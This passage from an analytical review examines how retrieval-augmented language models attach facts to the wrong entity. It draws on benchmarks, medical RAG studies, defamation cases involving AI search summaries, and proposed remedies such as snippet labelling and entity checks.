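*MEBench* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,780 questions of this kind, such as how many fellows of the ACM, a society for computer scientists, come from MIT. A question involves 409 entities on average, with the evidence spread over many Wikipedia pages. The best system answered 59% correctly.

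The breakdown by number of entities comes from a preprint version, Lin's *MEBench* (2025), which tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3-8B.

| Entities involved | Test questions | GPT-4 with retrieval | Llama-3-8B with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 196 | 72.9% | 50.0% |
| 11 to 100 | 393 | 63.8% | 44.7% |
| More than 100 | 785 | 35.7% | 21.2% |
| All | 1,374 | 59.3% | 32.5% |

At least one of the four figures in the GPT-4 column must be wrong, because the first three, weighted by the number of questions, average 49.0%, not the stated 59.3%. The Llama figures are consistent (32.0% against the stated 32.5%), and both models show the same steep decline, so the trend is probably real.

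Misbinding that grows with the number of entities could explain that decline. Lin suggests that similar names, such as Paris the person and Paris the city, cause some of it, but the paper doesn't test this. Other explanations are at least as good, because the count also comes out wrong if the search misses a single fellow or if the model finds everyone but adds badly. GPT-4 with retrieval got 76.3% of the comparison questions right but only 41.0% of the statistical ones, which suggests that gathering or calculating was a large part of the difficulty.

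MEBench does have a finer measure, called Entity-Attributed F1. Before answering, the model extracts triples of entity, attribute and value, such as (Anna Berg, occupation, cardiologist). A triple counts only if all three parts match the reference exactly. The score combines precision, the share of extracted triples that are right, with recall, the share of reference triples that the model found:

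F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4 with retrieval scored 0.71 and Llama-3-8B with retrieval scored 0.39. A value from the wrong entity lowers this score, but so does a missing or invented one. The paper reports only the total score, so the share of errors that come from mixing up entities is unknown.

### Summaries of several documents

The highest error rate in this literature comes from summarisation. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, to summarise the information on a given subtopic in two to ten documents. On average, up to 45% of the content in summaries of news articles was hallucinated, and up to 75% in summaries of conversations.

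Those figures count some true statements as hallucinations, so they don't show that most of a summary is false. Each document came with a list of the points it makes, and a statement in the summary counted as hallucinated if it matched none of the listed points on the requested subtopic. A true sentence about a different subtopic therefore counted as a hallucination, as did a vague closing remark. For conversations, counting partial matches as correct rather than incorrect also changed the results by about 30%.

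The researchers then read more than 700 statements by hand and sorted the errors into four overlapping categories: empty or overly general statements, breaches of the instructions, details that distort the source, and fabrications. There was no separate category for attributes attached to the wrong entity, but such an error would presumably count as a distorted detail or a fabrication. In the news summaries, those two categories together made up 9% to 40% of each model's errors, depending on the model and the instructions. Misbinding can't have been more than that, and was probably a good deal less, because the distorted details also included exaggerations and oversimplified claims.

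For most of the models, the hallucination rate changed by only about five percentage points between two documents and ten. Record-linkage theory's prediction about false matches suggests that mixing might increase with the number of documents. The small change isn't much evidence against the theory, since misbinding could easily rise without noticeably affecting such a broad measure.

A side experiment seems more relevant to search. The researchers asked for summaries of subtopics that were absent from the documents and told the models to reply that they had found nothing. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway in up to 79% of cases, and GPT-4o in up to 44%. Something similar might happen when a user asks about the cardiologist's awards and the search returns only other people's awards. The researchers didn't trace where the content came from, so we can't tell whether it came from the wrong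 subject.

### Filling in a table

Tables should make misbinding easier to see, because every cell belongs to one entity and one attribute. For *SUMIE*, Hwang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) generated 200 fictional entities, such as hotels and restaurants, and seven paragraphs about each. They tested models on updating the entity's table after every paragraph by adding new attributes and revising old ones.

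About four of the 12 sentences in a typical paragraph were distractors. Some described another entity of the same kind, so a paragraph about HOTEL1 might mention the vibrant atmosphere at HOTEL2. Others described a person in terms that would suit a hotel, such as a metaphor comparing someone's empathy to a sprawling garden. Both kinds of distractor explicitly identified their subject.

The researchers then removed the distractors and ran Gemini Pro again with the same method.

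| Paragraphs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| With distractors | 82.8% | 72.5% |
| Without distractors | 96.8% | 74.5% |

Precision here is the share of the table's entries that are correct. For every 100 correct entries, the model made about 21 wrong ones when the distractors were included and about three without them. More than four-fifths of the wrong entries therefore seem to have come from sentences about something else. Because those sentences named their subjects, these would be pairing errors rather than identity errors.

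This is the clearest estimate of the share of misbinding from any test with differently named entities, and it rests on a comparison rather than a guess about what caused a low score. However, the paper doesn't report the two kinds of distractor separately, and a metaphor about a person would be unusual in search results. Names like HOTEL1 and HOTEL2 are also harder to keep apart than Berg and Lind. Removing the distractors shortened the text by about a third, which may itself have improved the answers. Gemini Pro also helped grade the tables by matching entries to the reference. A manual check found it right about 90% of the time, so a figure as small as three wrong entries is only approximate.

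The mixing didn't require many sources. Precision with distractors was only 80.0% after the first paragraph, compared with 97.2% without them, and it rose slightly as more paragraphs were added. Combining several documents makes the prompt more likely to include sentences about other entities, but a single article that mentions two hotels could cause the same problem.

SUMIE's paragraphs are artificial, and each table covers one entity. A research assistant that fills in a table of fifty companies from the web also has to find the pages, and it could attach each company's values to any of the 49 others.

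### A scoring rule that separates misbinding

Most of these benchmarks could measure misbinding by adding the matching rule that Xu and colleagues used in their picture test. If the target is object t, its correct attribute is aₜ, and the model answers â, then:

- the answer is correct if â = aₜ
- it is misbinding if â = aⱼ for some other object j in the group
- otherwise it is another kind of error, such as a colour that none of the objects has

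One can then report misbinding as a share of all questions, which shows how often users will meet the error, or as a share of wrong answers, which shows how many of a model's remaining errors are misbinding. The other benchmarks leave out this second measure. Applying the rule requires no human judge or second model once the attributes are labeled. People who checked 200 of the program's classifications agreed with all of them.

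Some questions ask where an object is rather than what colour it is. In a group of three cars, any wrong position belongs to another car, so the second measure automatically counts every such error as misbinding. The last column of this table excludes these questions and the yes-or-no ones, leaving the 4,261 that ask for an attribute.

| Model | Correct answers, all questions | Wrong answers that match another object, all questions | Wrong answers that match another object, attribute questions |
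|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 50% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.1% | 29% | 25% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.7% | 60% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9% | 57% | 48% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 72.3% | 67% | 57% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71.2% | 66% | 58% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4% | 75% | 66% |

Qwen3-VL-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash are almost equally accurate, but misbinding makes up a noticeably larger share of Qwen3-VL-Plus's errors, a difference that accuracy scores alone don't show.

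Even the last column counts some errors that aren't misbinding, because a wrong guess can match another object by luck. Suppose there are three cars of different colours and ten colours that a model might plausibly name. A model that guesses among the nine wrong colours will hit one of the other two cars 2/9 of the time, or 22%. Call this chance rate q. If a share p of the wrong answers are true misbindings and the rest are random guesses, the observed share s of matching answers is:

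s = p + (1 − p)q

Solving for p gives:

p = (s − q)/(1 − q)

With q at 22%, the 66% for LLaVA-1.5 implies that about 56% of its errors were true misbindings, while the 25% for Gemini implies only about 4%. These numbers aren't estimates, because the figure of ten colours is invented and real colour mistakes aren't random (silver and grey are easy to confuse). But they show that a low raw match rate can badly overstate misbinding.

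The same rule would work on text. If the question is where Anna Berg moved, the wrong answer "Bergen" counts as misbinding because it matches Lind in the snippets, while "Toronto" matches nobody and counts as a different kind of error. Chattaraj and Raj did much the same when they counted how many wrong values came from the right category and how many from a different one. *MEBench* has a table of each entity's attributes, so applying the rule to its wrong triples would require no new data.

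Chance matches are a bigger problem in text than in pictures, however. If 40 of 100 computer scientists in the input are American, a wrong answer of "American" will always match someone. A test should use attributes that only one entity has, or estimate the rate of chance matches and correct for it. Removing the other entity's snippet and asking again would be better still, because a model that keeps giving the same answer can't have taken it from that snippet.

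The rule also gives a rough way to tell identity errors from pairing errors. A mistake is more likely to be an identity error if the attribute belongs to someone with the same name, and a pairing error if the names differ.

Measuring these mix-ups requires knowing which entity each attribute in the input belongs to. AmbigBio and AmbigDocs meet this requirement because every passage comes from a page about one entity. For ordinary search results, someone would first have to open the full articles and label the snippets. Otherwise, a mix-up like the cardiologist's fine would be counted as correct.

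## Deployed systems: measured error rates and disputed cases

In *Deceptive Grounding*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) measured such mix-ups in a system already in use. They studied how medical RAG systems answer questions about a drug and a disease, and looked for answers about drug X that rest on the clinical evidence for drug Y. They call this error deceptive grounding because the citations lead to real documents containing real evidence, but the evidence is about the wrong drug.

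The deployed system made the error in 7.8% of 740 drug-disease pairs, or about 58. With a sample of that size, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 6% and 10%. The rate for recently approved drugs was 13.6%, so the rate for the others was below 7.8%. If a quarter of the pairs involved recently approved drugs, for example, the rate for the rest would be about 5.9%. At the overall rate, someone who used the system to compare ten drugs would have a 56% chance of encountering at least one such error, assuming the errors are independent. This appears to be the first published rate of misbinding in a deployed system, and it covers only one system in one field.

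Search probably contributes to the higher rate for new drugs. Few trials of a new drug exist, so a search for its effect on a disease is likely to return trials of older drugs for the same disease. Even for ordinary medical questions, Kim, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* that only 22% of the top 16 passages were relevant, or three or four per question.

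Safeguards that help with older drugs may also not cover new ones. *Faithful by Design* (2026) tested a system that summarises clinical trials. Its search used a knowledge graph, a database of medical entities and the relations between them, to favour passages about the right concepts. But the graph stopped at December 2020 and did not cover 43.2% of the 13,746 abstracts in the collection. For therapies studied after that date, the search relied on similarity of meaning alone, and passages about two drugs for the same disease are similar in meaning. Neither of these studies traced wrong-drug errors, so this explanation is an inference. Models may also have learned less about new drugs in training, which would make it harder for them to detect that a result belongs to a different drug.

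### Controlled tests on 13 models

Caruzzo and colleagues also tested 13 models on a factorial benchmark, which varies several conditions independently to separate their effects. Under the hardest conditions, the rate of deceptive grounding ranged from 8% to 87% across models. Because the researchers designed those conditions to provoke the error, the rates show how much models differ in susceptibility rather than how often users will encounter it. The similarity between the lowest rate and the deployed system's 7.8% is probably a coincidence.

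Models with extra medical or biomedical training reached 86.7%, so the worst of the 13 was presumably one of them. Caruzzo and colleagues conclude that specialisation makes the failure worse. This is surprising, because a model that knows more about drugs should find them easier to tell apart. Perhaps medical training teaches models to summarise evidence confidently even when it doesn't fit the question. But medical models are often built on smaller or older general models, which may be weaker for other reasons. The fairest comparison is between a medical model and the general model it was built on.

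The researchers then ran an ablation, removing the clinical evidence about specific drugs from the retrieved documents to see which failures depended on it. Deceptive grounding disappeared, and every remaining failure was confabulation, in which the model supplied evidence that the documents didn't contain.

The error disappears almost by definition, since a model can't present drug Y's retrieved results as drug X's if the documents contain no such results. The failures that replaced it are more informative. Models produced evidence from elsewhere instead of reporting that they had none. Caruzzo and colleagues conclude that the same trigger causes both failures. The most likely trigger is a question that the documents can't answer. GPT-4o behaved in much the same way when Belem and colleagues asked it to summarise subtopics that were missing from the documents.

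Of the three causes of misbinding, a pairing error fits best, because the two drugs have different names and the wrong evidence came from the retrieved text. It may still differ from the pairing errors in the activation experiments, where the model fetched the wrong attribute even though the text contained the right one, because here the right attribute may not be in the text at all. A model could correctly link each trial to its drug and still offer drug Y's trial because nothing closer was available. If so, stronger binding inside the model wouldn't prevent the error.

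Some of the confabulations may also be intrusions from training, in which the model remembered a real trial of a third drug.

### Why faithfulness checks pass these answers

A faithfulness check tests whether the retrieved text supports an answer. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) describes how such checkers split the answer into claims and compare each one with the evidence. The comparison often uses natural language inference (NLI), in which a model judges whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

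Suppose a doctor asks whether drug X works against lung cancer, and the search finds only a trial of drug Y in which tumours shrank in 40% of patients. The model might name drug X in its answer, or it might omit the name because the doctor has already given it. The table gives each wording's results on four tests.

| Test | "In a trial, tumours shrank in 40% of patients." | "Drug X shrank tumours in 40% of patients." |
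|---|---|---|
| The cited document exists | Pass | Pass |
| No document contradicts the claim | Pass | Pass |
| A document supports the claim | Pass | Fail |
| The evidence is about drug X | Fail | Fail |

The first wording is a true statement about the trial and misleads only as an answer to a question about drug X. A check that compares the answer with the documents doesn't include the question. A strict test of support should flag the second wording, as well as the claim that Berg moved to Bergen. But some popular scores penalize only contradictions, and a trial of drug Y doesn't contradict a claim about drug X.

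*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows how lenient such a score can be. It used DeepEval, which measures faithfulness as the absence of claims that contradict the retrieved text. Answers written from retrieved passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902 out of 1, while answers written without passages scored 0.978 because there was nothing for them to contradict. In *Faithful by Design*, unsupported claims were the most common fault in the summaries and the one NLI scoring was worst at detecting.

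Checking claims against outside knowledge might help. *MedRAGChecker* matches the drugs and diseases in each claim to a biomedical knowledge graph. If the graph linked only drug Y to lung cancer, that would cast doubt on the answer about drug X. But such graphs are incomplete, so a missing link could mean that the claim is false or that the drug is too new to be in the graph, and the deployed system made the most errors on new drugs.

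Caruzzo and colleagues instead built a detector for the last row of the table. It checks whether the cited evidence applies to the drug in the question. Against human judgements, it had a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 98.7%. They adjusted both figures by inverse probability weighting, which gives less weight to the kinds of answer that reviewers checked more often, so that the sample represents the whole set.

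At the deployed system's rate, 78 of every 1,000 answers would be deceptively grounded. The detector would catch 77 of them and miss one, and at 97.0% precision it would raise two or three false alarms. But precision depends on how common the error is. If half of the answers in the human check had been deceptive, 97.0% precision would mean that the detector wrongly flagged about 3% of the good ones. At that rate, it would raise 28 false alarms per 1,000 of the deployed system's answers, and its precision would fall to 73%.

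Caruzzo and colleagues report that no existing framework includes this check. D-FActScore comes close, because it compares each fact with one person's page, but Chiang and Lee designed it for biographies of namesakes. The drug detector would work poorly on namesakes. Two drugs nearly always have different names, and the main complication is that one drug can have several, such as paracetamol and acetaminophen. The detector would have to solve the record-linkage problem before it could reject the snippet about the Oslo fine as evidence about the cardiologist.

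### Publishers and another company's bills

There seems to be no comparable error rate for the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. The most detailed public evidence about them comes from lawsuits, which can't be used to estimate a rate because people sue only if they notice an error, are harmed by it and can afford a lawyer. Courts therefore hear about criminal convictions attributed to the wrong person, but never about prizes attributed to the wrong person. Search companies also seldom disclose the text that the model received, which is needed to tell the three causes apart.

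A German case comes closest to providing that text. In January 2026, when someone typed the name of Verlagshaus24, a Munich publishing group's online shop, into Google, the search box suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam). Google's AI Overview, its automatic summary of search results, then began "Yes, [company] is known for dubious business practices", as *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* translates it. The group and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines as GeraMond, asked a regional court for an injunction, and the court granted most of it on 28 May (LG München I, 2026).

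The first source in the Overview was a law firm's warning about another company. The court found that this article doesn't mention the publishers. Yet one Overview contained the claim that the shop billed customers for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that never took place, and the court concluded that this claim recognisably came from the article. The law firm had therefore made the allegation about another company.

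Other claims in the Overviews had different origins.

| Claim about the publishers | Likely origin | Did the court ban it? |
|---|---|---|
| They bill for services after phone calls that didn't happen | The article about another company | Yes |
| They are connected with other, named companies | None of the linked pages | Yes |
| They trick customers into paid subscriptions | Probably warnings about the other companies, since the customer reviews don't allege it | Yes |
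| They don't unlock paid content and ignore written enquiries | Possibly reviews of the publishers themselves | Yes, because Google hadn't shown it to be true |
| They work with a certain debt collector | Unclear | No, because the publishers hadn't shown it to be false |

The first row is the only well-documented case of misbinding, and the third is a probable one. In the fourth row, a model repeats unverified complaints about the right company, which is a different problem. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* reports that nobody had accused the publishers of misconduct, but the ruling describes negative reviews and forum posts that Google submitted as evidence. The court held that reviews by unknown users didn't establish the facts.

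An identity error seems the best explanation for the billing claim, with the model mistaking a warning about one firm for a warning about another. The published ruling blacks out the other companies' names, so readers can't judge how similar they are. The Overviews also claimed that the publishers often change their name to be harder to trace. If the model had merged several firms into one, that firm would have several names, which might explain this claim. But the claim may have come from forum posts that Google pointed to, in which customers complained about the publishers changing names and web addresses. A pairing error is also possible, because the Overviews named the other companies separately and described them as connected with the publishers.

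The judges accepted that there was no connection based on a sworn statement, which Google didn't rebut with evidence. That is enough for an interim injunction, but it isn't a finding after a full trial. An update to *When AI commits character assassination* (2026) reports that a Google spokesperson told the website Xpert.Digital that the company disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal, and described the errors as specific and narrow.

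The court also reasoned that Google could have compared the Overview with its source pages, but hadn't done so even after the publishers complained. For the billing claim, a very simple version of the drug detector would have been enough, because a search of the law firm's article for the name Verlagshaus24 would have found nothing. Later Overviews for similar searches warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning.

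### Two men called Battle

In *Battle v. Microsoft*, filed in federal court in Maryland in 2023, an aerospace educator named Jeffery Battle sued over a summary in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The summary listed his business titles and then added, after a "however", that Battle had been sentenced to 18 years in prison for conspiring to wage war against the United States. The man who received that sentence was Jeffrey Leon Battle, whose first name is spelled slightly differently.

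This looks like a typical identity error. The "however" suggests one man with a surprising past, since no one would use it to connect facts about two strangers. As in the biography of Dick Hanley, each half was true of a real person. Other explanations are harder to rule out than the wording suggests. The model could have learned about the conviction in training, since it was in the news two decades earlier. The public record doesn't include the text that Bing's model received, and no judge has decided whether Microsoft was at fault because the court sent the dispute to arbitration in 2024.

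### A life sentence in Butner

The two men in *Keene v. Google*, a case before a federal court in Illinois, have names that are nothing alike. James Keene is a former FBI operative whose story became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his complaint alleges that Google described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence without parole, and later as serving it for the murders of three women. He complained to Google in May 2025. He alleges that in June 2026 an AI Overview again described him as serving a life sentence and placed him in Butner, North Carolina.

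The details closely resemble those of Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. *Black Bird* is about Keene's time in prison for a drug offence, when he befriended Hall to obtain a confession. Hall is serving life without parole for a kidnapping, and public accounts of his case place him in the federal prison at Butner. Any search for Keene is likely to return pages that discuss both men. *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025), a report from the legal news service Mealey's, describes the disputed summary as combining a past drug conviction with a current life sentence for murder. The drug conviction fits Keene, and the life sentence resembles Hall's.

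If the Overview drew on a page about both men, it made a pairing error, much like attributing Lind's move to Berg. But the series made the story famous, so the model could also have learned about Hall in training and added his sentence without retrieving it. The first summary's credit to Wikipedia doesn't establish that the model retrieved a page there, because a model can write "according to Wikipedia" without having retrieved anything from it, and Keene's complaint says the article didn't contain the claim. The error's return after a year doesn't help decide between the causes either, since the same pages might come up in every search or the same association might persist in the model's weights.

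Other statements in the complaint are probably distortions of Keene's own past rather than misbinding, because no other person is an obvious source for them. Overviews from July and September 2026 allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a former kingpin, and reported a ten-year sentence for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. Keene says he never sold guns, never faced weapons charges and was never a kingpin.

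All of this remains alleged. The quotations come from Keene's complaint, and no court has found that Google published them or is liable for them. In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin decided only that part of the case was strong enough to proceed. Google had argued that Overviews aren't statements of fact, because a disclaimer warns that AI may make mistakes. The judge treated whether the disclaimer had appeared as a disputed question. Keene also claims that Google apologised to him privately and blamed an unknown error in its AI.

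If the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, Keene's lawyers could ask for the text the model received. A page describing Hall's life sentence would suggest a pairing error, while its absence would suggest an intrusion from training.

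## Trials of remedies: labelling, separating, checking and asking

A remedy for misbinding can also test what caused it. Suppose someone adds the words "property developer" to the snippet about the Oslo fine and changes nothing else. If the fine then disappears from the cardiologist's profile, the model had taken the snippet to be about the cardiologist. If the fine stays, the error probably has another cause.

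Developers have tried four remedies. Labelling adds identifying details to each snippet. Separating means collecting the facts about one entity at a time and writing only from those. Checking compares the finished text with its sources. With asking, the system declines to act on an identification it can't support. The table shows the expected effect of each remedy on the three errors in the Oslo profile.

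| Remedy | The fine (identity error) | The move to Bergen (pairing error) | The novelist's prize (intrusion from training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Prevented, if the label is right | Not prevented | Perhaps less likely |
| Separating | Prevented, if the sorting is right | Prevented, if the extraction is right | Not prevented |
| Checking | Caught only by comparing people, not names | Caught | Caught |
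| Asking | Left out or flagged | Not prevented | Not prevented |

Few trials were designed to distinguish between these causes. Most measure search quality or overall answer accuracy, so they only partly test the table.

### Putting the identity back into a snippet

In *Decontextualization* (2021), Choi, Palomaki and colleagues defined the basic operation behind labelling, which is rewriting a sentence so that it stands alone. The rewrite is valid if a reader can interpret it without the surrounding text and it is true under the same conditions as the original was in context. Typical edits replace "she" with a name, complete a partial name, or add a phrase such as "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival".

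Annotators applied this definition to 11,290 Wikipedia sentences to create training data for a model. They rewrote 60%, left 31% unchanged, and judged that 9% couldn't be made to stand alone with small edits. An earlier pilot had found newspaper text much harder to rewrite, so the method may work less well for profiles built from news.

Choi and colleagues treated a description of a named person, such as "an English naturalist and biologist" for Charles Darwin, as optional. Someone following that rule could leave the snippet about the fine unchanged, because it already has a full name and a city.

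Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, argue that a claim about a person needs to describe them when several people share their name. For example, a claim about Ann Jansson should specify that she is the Swedish footballer. They call a claim a molecular fact if it identifies its subject uniquely while adding as little as possible.

The second condition exists because extra details can make a true claim look false. If the claim also included Jansson's date of birth and club, a checker would have to find a source that confirmed those too. Of the rewordings that preserve the meaning, Gunjal and Durrett therefore prefer the one that the most documents fully support. For the Oslo snippet, "The city fined the property developer Anna Berg 400,000 kroner" would be enough. "Anna Berg, who bought two warehouses on the waterfront" would identify the same woman, but fewer articles would confirm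 the purchase.

Anthropic introduced a related method, Contextual Retrieval, in 2024. It adds a note in front of each piece of a document, leaving the piece itself unchanged. A language model reads the whole document and the piece, then writes a note of 50 to 100 tokens explaining where the piece fits in. In Anthropic's example, the sentence about a company's 3% revenue growth gets a note identifying ACME Corp and the second quarter of 2023. The system adds the notes before it indexes the documents, so it can reuse them for every later question. Anthropic put the cost at $1.02 per million tokens of documents.

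The notes improved search. In Anthropic's tests, the share of relevant documents missing from the top 20 results fell from 5.7% to 3.7% when the embeddings included the notes. It fell to 2.9% when a keyword index included them too, and to 1.9% when a reranker was added. The reranker would probably have helped without the notes, so the last drop is probably not due to them alone.

### Better search and better attribution

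Labels can help a search system find the right contract among nearly identical ones. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) searched 362 non-disclosure agreements with questions that named the relevant agreement. More than 95% of the pieces of text that a standard system retrieved came from the wrong document. Across four sets of legal documents, starting each piece with a summary of its source document, about 150 characters long, roughly halved the rate of such mistakes.

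Anthropic had also tried general document summaries and saw very limited gains. The types of document used may explain the difference. Non-disclosure agreements are much alike except for details such as the parties' names, which a short summary restores. Anthropic's tests used code, fiction and scientific papers, where the subject is often clear from the piece itself. Reuter and colleagues also had lawyers help design summaries that listed more of the distinguishing legal details, but these did no better than the general ones.

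The questions in the legal test contained the name that the summary restored. A label that gave only the name Anna Berg wouldn't help in the same way with a question about her, since both women have that name. The label and the question would each need to include "cardiologist" or "property developer".

Hou and Chen measured separately how much labels help in finding a passage and in judging it. They gave the labels to the search model, the reranker, both or neither, and scored the final ranking from 0 to 1.

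| Who received the notes | Score of the final ranking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.648 |
| Search model only | 0.692 |
| Reranker only | 0.694 |
| Both | 0.759 |

The gain from giving notes to the reranker alone is more relevant to misbinding, because the search results stayed the same. But the reranker only judged relevance and didn't write anything, so the trial can't show whether labels stop a model from giving one person another's attributes when it writes.

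In *Reconstructing Context*, Merola and Singh (2025) compared the answers a small model wrote using Contextual Retrieval with those it wrote using ordinary retrieval, and found no notable difference in quality. Their resources limited them to 50 questions and about 300 documents. They tested the answers on short passages rather than full documents, so there was little context to add. They also didn't count misattributions. The result is therefore weak evidence against labelling.

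AmbigDocs provides better evidence that labels have limits. In its tests, models merged namesakes even though every passage came with its title, so the errors can't be due to retrieval losing identifying details. The models either didn't use those details or didn't pass them on to the reader.

A clean test would give a model the same snippets with and without labels that a person had verified. Anthropic suggests passing the notes to the model that writes the answer, clearly distinguished from the original text, but published no results for this. The closest result is from Jang and colleagues, whose models read text better when full names replaced pronouns.

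### When the label is wrong

A label can also introduce an error. Hou and Chen point out that labelling a passage about someone else with an executive's name makes it score higher for questions about the executive. They trained their note-writing models with a reward for good search results, and a second model penalised notes that the source didn't support. In a manual check of 200 passages, 4.5% of the resulting notes contained a factual error, compared with 16.0% without the penalty.

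Without the penalty, errors were more than three times as common, but the same model's ranking score was only slightly lower, at 0.830 compared with 0.853. A developer who monitored only search quality could easily miss the false labels.

If each note independently has a 4.5% chance of being wrong, a profile written from ten snippets has a 37% chance of including at least one wrong note. Many of these errors would concern a date or a topic rather than a person. But a note that called the fined woman a cardiologist would be worse than no note, because the snippet would then support the false statement.

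Even an accurate label could mislead a model. "From a profile of the cardiologist Anna Berg" might correctly describe the source of the snippet about her and Lind, but it would also put her name directly before a sentence about his move to Bergen. No one seems to have tested whether labels cause pairing errors in this way.

### Collecting facts one entity at a time

Separating takes the facts apart before the model writes. A system could do it in four steps:

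1. List every person whom the snippets mention, counting namesakes separately.
2. Go through the snippets one at a time and extract each fact with the person it belongs to.
3. Put the facts in a table, with the evidence for each assignment.
4. Write the profile from the rows for the requested person only.

For the Oslo profile, a careful extraction would produce this table.

| Person | Fact | Evidence of who it is |
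|---|---|---|
| Anna Berg, cardiologist | Runs the heart-failure clinic | Title and occupation |
| Anna Berg, cardiologist | Worked with Jonas Lind until last year | Title "Dr" |
| Jonas Lind | Moved to Bergen last year | Surname in the same sentence |
| Anna Berg, property developer | Bought two warehouses | Occupation |
| Anna Berg, not identified | Fined 400,000 kroner | Name and city only |

Bergen isn't in the cardiologist's two rows, so a model writing from those rows alone can't transfer it from Lind to the cardiologist. The model still has to pair Lind with his move during extraction, but it works from one short snippet, which the experiments on long lists suggest should be easier. Bogdan and Lindsey also found that most models were almost perfect on their difficult sentences about Alice and Bob once each fact had its own sentence.

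Separation has no obvious effect on intrusion from training, because the model that writes the profile still receives the name "Anna Berg" and could still add the novelist's prize. A sparse table may even leave more gaps for the model to fill from its training.

There are few published figures on separating. The closest thing to a trial is Hwang and colleagues' *SUMIE*, in which Gemini Pro built a table for one entity, such as a hotel, at a time. Most of the wrong entries still seem to have come from sentences about something else, so separating did not stop the model from recording facts about another hotel.

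Wang and colleagues separate the sources by document instead. In their system, MADAM-RAG, a different copy of a language model answers the question from each document alone. The copies then debate their answers over several rounds, and another component combines the results. If the documents describe different people, the system can give several answers. In one of the paper's examples, the debate can reveal that three documents describe the same basketball player and that two of the documents are unreliable.

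This keeps facts from different documents apart at first, but the system still has to decide during the debate which documents describe the same person. The copy that read only the snippet about the fine would have no information about the woman beyond that snippet. Separating by document also doesn't help distinguish Berg from Lind, who are in the same snippet.

A third arrangement sorts mentions by entity before anyone asks a question. *Follow the Entities* (2026) links the mentions of each entity across a whole collection, and an agent uses the entities to navigate between documents. This should help gather evidence about one subject that is scattered over many sources. But an early mistake would also last longer, because if the index joined the two Anna Bergs, every later question about either woman would start from the joined entry.

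### What happens when the sorting is wrong

If the first step assigns the fine to the cardiologist, the profile will include it, however carefully the model writes. The wording may even be more confident than before, because the warehouses, which might have indicated a second woman, are now in someone else's rows. Checking the profile against the table would not catch the error, because the table also lists the fine under the cardiologist's name.

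Sorting errors also come in groups, whereas an ordinary pairing error usually moves a single fact. If the system assigns an article about the developer to the cardiologist, it attaches every fact in the article to the wrong person. Six misattributed facts from one article would agree with one another, and a reader could take that agreement for confirmation.

To limit the damage, the table can keep the original sentence next to each fact, so that a later step can recheck which entity it describes. It can also have a place for facts not yet assigned to any entity, as in the last row above. Otherwise, the system must assign every fact to some entity and will make definite claims without evidence.

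Separation would be a much better test of causes if a person sorted the snippets by hand. If every snippet were under the right woman, any remaining errors couldn't come from confusing the two women. A model that still wrote that Berg moved to Bergen would have made a pairing error, and one that added the prize would have drawn on its training, so errors from these two causes could be counted.

### What an entity check has to compare

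Ordinary faithfulness checks ask whether a source supports a claim. To catch misbinding between namesakes, a check also has to establish that the claim and the source concern the same person. That takes several comparisons:

1. Write out the claim with its subject fully identified, as in "The Oslo cardiologist Anna Berg was fined 400,000 kroner."
2. Find the attribute in the cited passage and determine whom the passage gives it to. The presence of Berg's name somewhere in the passage isn't enough.
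3. Compare the identifying details of that person with those in the claim, such as occupation, age and employer.
4. Decide whether the two are the same person, different people, or impossible to tell apart on the evidence.

The claim about the move to Bergen fails at the second step because the passage attributes the move to Lind. The claim about the prize also fails there because none of the snippets mentions it. The claim about the fine reaches the fourth step, where the checker should conclude that the snippet can't settle the matter. The checker should then open the full newspaper article, whose first paragraph identifies the developer.

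Gunjal and Durrett tested the first of these steps on 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's biographies of namesakes. An automatic checker compared each claim with the Wikipedia pages of everyone who shared the name. Its judgement counted as correct only if it matched the human annotators' judgement and, for a supported claim, relied on the right person's page.

| Form of the claim | All claims judged correctly | Supported claims judged correctly | Unsupported claims rejected |
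|---|---|---|---|
| Short fact, unchanged | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% |
| Rewritten with a simple instruction to add context | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% |
| Rewritten with the prompt of SAFE, an existing fact-checking method | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% |
| Molecular fact | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% |

Identifying the subject helped, but the results in the last column are still poor. The figures imply that about 115 of the claims were unsupported. The checker accepted roughly 90 of these in their original form and about 70 when they were rewritten as molecular facts. Most false claims were therefore still matched to a page that seemed to support them.

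The simple instruction had the best overall score, but often added too much. In a manual review of 25 claims per method, 56% of its rewritten claims contained unnecessary detail, compared with 24% of the molecular facts. With either method, about a quarter of the claims remained ambiguous. Adding detail can also stop a true claim from matching any page. The share of claims that were true but unmatched rose from 1.8% to 4.8% with molecular facts.

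The method is also weaker for people who aren't famous, because it relies on what the model learned in training to decide whether a name is ambiguous. That may include several well-known people called Charles Osgood, but probably not a property developer in Oslo. For Anna Berg, it would be better to check whether the search results themselves seem to describe more than one person.

### Why a citation is not an entity check

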